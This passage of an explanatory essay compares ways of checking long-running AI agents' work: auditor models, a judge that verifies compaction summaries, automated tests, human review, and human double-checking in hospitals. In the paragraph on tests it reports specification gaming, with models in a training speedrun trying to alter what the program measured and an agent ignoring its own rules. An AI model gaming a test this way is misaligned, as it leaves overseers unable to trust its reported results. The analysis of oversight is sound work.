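The gain on WeaveBench is very large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from auditing, because Ma and colleagues did not test the system without the auditor. The manager, the fresh contexts, the division into small parts and the extra tokens may each have helped. On OSWorld, the new system also had command-line tools that the ordinary setup lacked. On WeaveBench, the auditor used 19% of the system's tokens, or about 45% as many as the ordinary setup used for the entire task.

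Of the 34 tasks that Opus 4.7 attempted, scores rose on 17 and fell on 10, and two went from full marks to zero. Chance probably explains part of the declines. Another cause is that the auditor checks the result against the manager's reading of the task, so it can confirm a wrong answer if that reading is wrong. Ma and colleagues saw this on tasks with hidden thresholds or unclear requirements.

The system helped most on tasks that left something to inspect. Success rose from 59% to 89% on system administration but fell from 92% to 75% on mathematics, though the fall amounts to only two runs out of 12. Repeated rounds of work can also fail to help a model that lacks the skill. On the card game FreeCell, Qwen used 68.8 million tokens with the system instead of 12.5 million, and its score dropped from 0.52 to 0.41. Opus, the stronger model, scored higher on the games with the system and used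 a third fewer tokens on average, presumably because it needed fewer repairs.

### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

The evidence is better for a verifier with a narrower job. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summaries that agents rely on after compaction. In one recorded failure, an agent had removed calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave another file alone. The summary misstated the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the program broke.

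Errors like this are hard to detect afterwards, because an agent that has only the summary will act consistently with it. Slipstream therefore lets the agent keep working with its full history while the summary is being written, typically for two to four more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and the plan behind those steps. If something is missing, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it. A few steps are usually enough to reveal an error. On software repairs, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behavior first did so within three steps.

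An agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 22.0% of the software repairs with ordinary compaction and 30.8% with Slipstream. That was the largest gain in 12 comparisons, and the smallest was 1.3 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues removed the judge and accepted every summary, the agent was still faster than with ordinary compaction, but its success rate fell back to about the same level, so the judge's check was responsible for the higher success rate.

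The judge rejected only 5% to 9% of summaries on these tasks, but a run can include several compactions. At a rejection rate of 7%, about 30% of runs with five compactions would contain at least one rejected summary. Using a judge with less than a quarter of the agent's parameters preserved most of the gain, probably because comparing a summary with a few steps is much easier than repairing software.

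These agents were small, and on the repairs they compacted their context after only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The timing of compaction barely affected the much stronger agents in Salle and colleagues' study, so those agents would probably gain less. Model judges also do worse when they have nothing concrete to compare, as with the philosophical arguments in METR's November update.

### Tests that a program can run

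When a program checks an agent's work, the agent's report doesn't affect the result, however convincing it is, and rerunning the check costs almost nothing. But the program checks only what somebody thought to test. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) cites research on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repairs, which found that a substantial share of the reported successes came from weak tests or from solutions in the models' training data.

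In August 2025, METR measured the difference between passing tests and finishing the job. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real software tasks, but none of its changes was ready to use because of problems such as missing documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time doing the task from scratch would take. The model is now old, but the tests would miss the same problems in a newer model's work.

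An agent may also try to score well on the test instead of doing the task. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which three models tried to train an image classifier as fast as possible. All three tried to change what the program measured, Claude Fable most persistently. Fable also found a method that beat the existing record, so a reviewer would have had to separate the real improvement from the manipulation.

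An agent can have a similar problem without tampering with the test. In OWE-Bench, most of the agents that made a finished solution worse saw no drop in their scores on the examples they could test. Hidden tests reveal this failure, but only after the agent has finished. If the agent sees the hidden test results during the run, it can start working toward passing those tests too.

### People reviewing agents

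A person can catch the problems that tests miss, but this takes time. No published experiment appears to have compared agents on the same long tasks with and without a person correcting them midway, and also counted the person's time. Zhou and colleagues came close, but they compared checking midway with checking at the end, and a person took part in every run.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The company's figure doesn't show how many of the other tasks a person could have rescued, or how long that would have taken.

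The best randomized evidence compares people working with and without AI, which is a different question, but it does include the time they spent checking. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, so they spent some of their time reading and correcting work they didn't keep.

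The tools have changed a lot since then. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of newer tools but consider their data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they are. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task. Any study of human review will have the same timing problem if reviewers supervise several agents at once.

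An employer can still estimate how much review is worth. Suppose a failed job takes a person L hours to redo, and a review raises the chance of success from s₀ to s₁. The review saves time only if it takes less than:

(s₁ − s₀) × L

If review raises the success rate on a two-hour job from 60% to 85%, the limit on review time is 30 minutes. If a better agent succeeds 90% of the time and review raises that to 95%, the limit is six minutes, although its work may take just as long to read. Reviewing that agent's work can still be worthwhile if a mistake would be much worse than having to redo the job.

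### How well people check one another

The surgical checklist is probably the best-known check on human work. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced one with 19 items at eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Before an operation, for example, the team confirms aloud who the patient is and which part of the body they will operate on. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. But the study compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control hospitals, so other improvements could have contributed.

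A larger study, which David Urbach and colleagues published in 2014, found much smaller improvements. It covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, had more favorable results. Complications followed 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it.

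Differences in how carefully staff used the checklist may explain part of the disagreement, since a team can tick every box without checking anything. The Ontario study measured what happened after hospitals adopted a checklist, not how well each team followed it. A written check doesn't help if the team or agent skips it, as the startup agent in *YC-Bench* did when it ignored its own rules.

Other experiments measure directly how many errors people find. Panko's students searched a spreadsheet with planted errors. In a simulation published by Amy Douglass and colleagues in 2018, nurses prepared medicines with two planted errors and were randomly assigned to check alone or in pairs. In a 1978 experiment, Glenford Myers had 59 experienced programmers look for 15 known errors in a 63-statement program. They found about a third of the errors, whether they ran the program alone or reviewed the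 code in groups of three.

| Who checked | What they checked | Share of errors found, or of checks that found the error |
|---|---|---|
| One student | Spreadsheet | 63% |
| Three students together | Spreadsheet | 83% |
| One nurse | Dose wrong for the patient's weight | 9% |
| Two nurses | Dose wrong for the patient's weight | 33% |
| One nurse | Wrong vial | 54% |
| Two nurses | Wrong vial | 100% |
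| Experienced programmers | Short program | About a third |

Whether nurses caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. Every pair noticed the wrong vial, but two thirds missed the wrong dose, which they could find only by redoing the calculation. GPT-4's 53% in 2023 doesn't show that it checks as well as a person, even though it falls between the nurses' two rates. It was looking for a mistake in a few lines of reasoning, where people had little trouble, and its score also includes solutions without any mistake. The checklist studies aren't comparable with the nurses' or GPT-4's results, because complications depend on much more than whether a team catches an error. To compare current models with people, researchers would have to give both the same long piece of work with the same planted errors.

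A second person also helps less if the first one influences the result. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A second nurse was supposed to check 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5% of these cases, the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, and only 1% of the doses got an independent check. When double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors, although each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Nurses who double-checked when they didn't have to made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general.

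Independence of this kind should be easier to arrange for agents than for hospital staff. A hospital has to persuade busy colleagues not to share their answers, but a harness can leave the first agent's answer out of the second agent's context. The check in LongHorizon-Harness is only partly independent, because its auditor reads the executor's report before inspecting the work.
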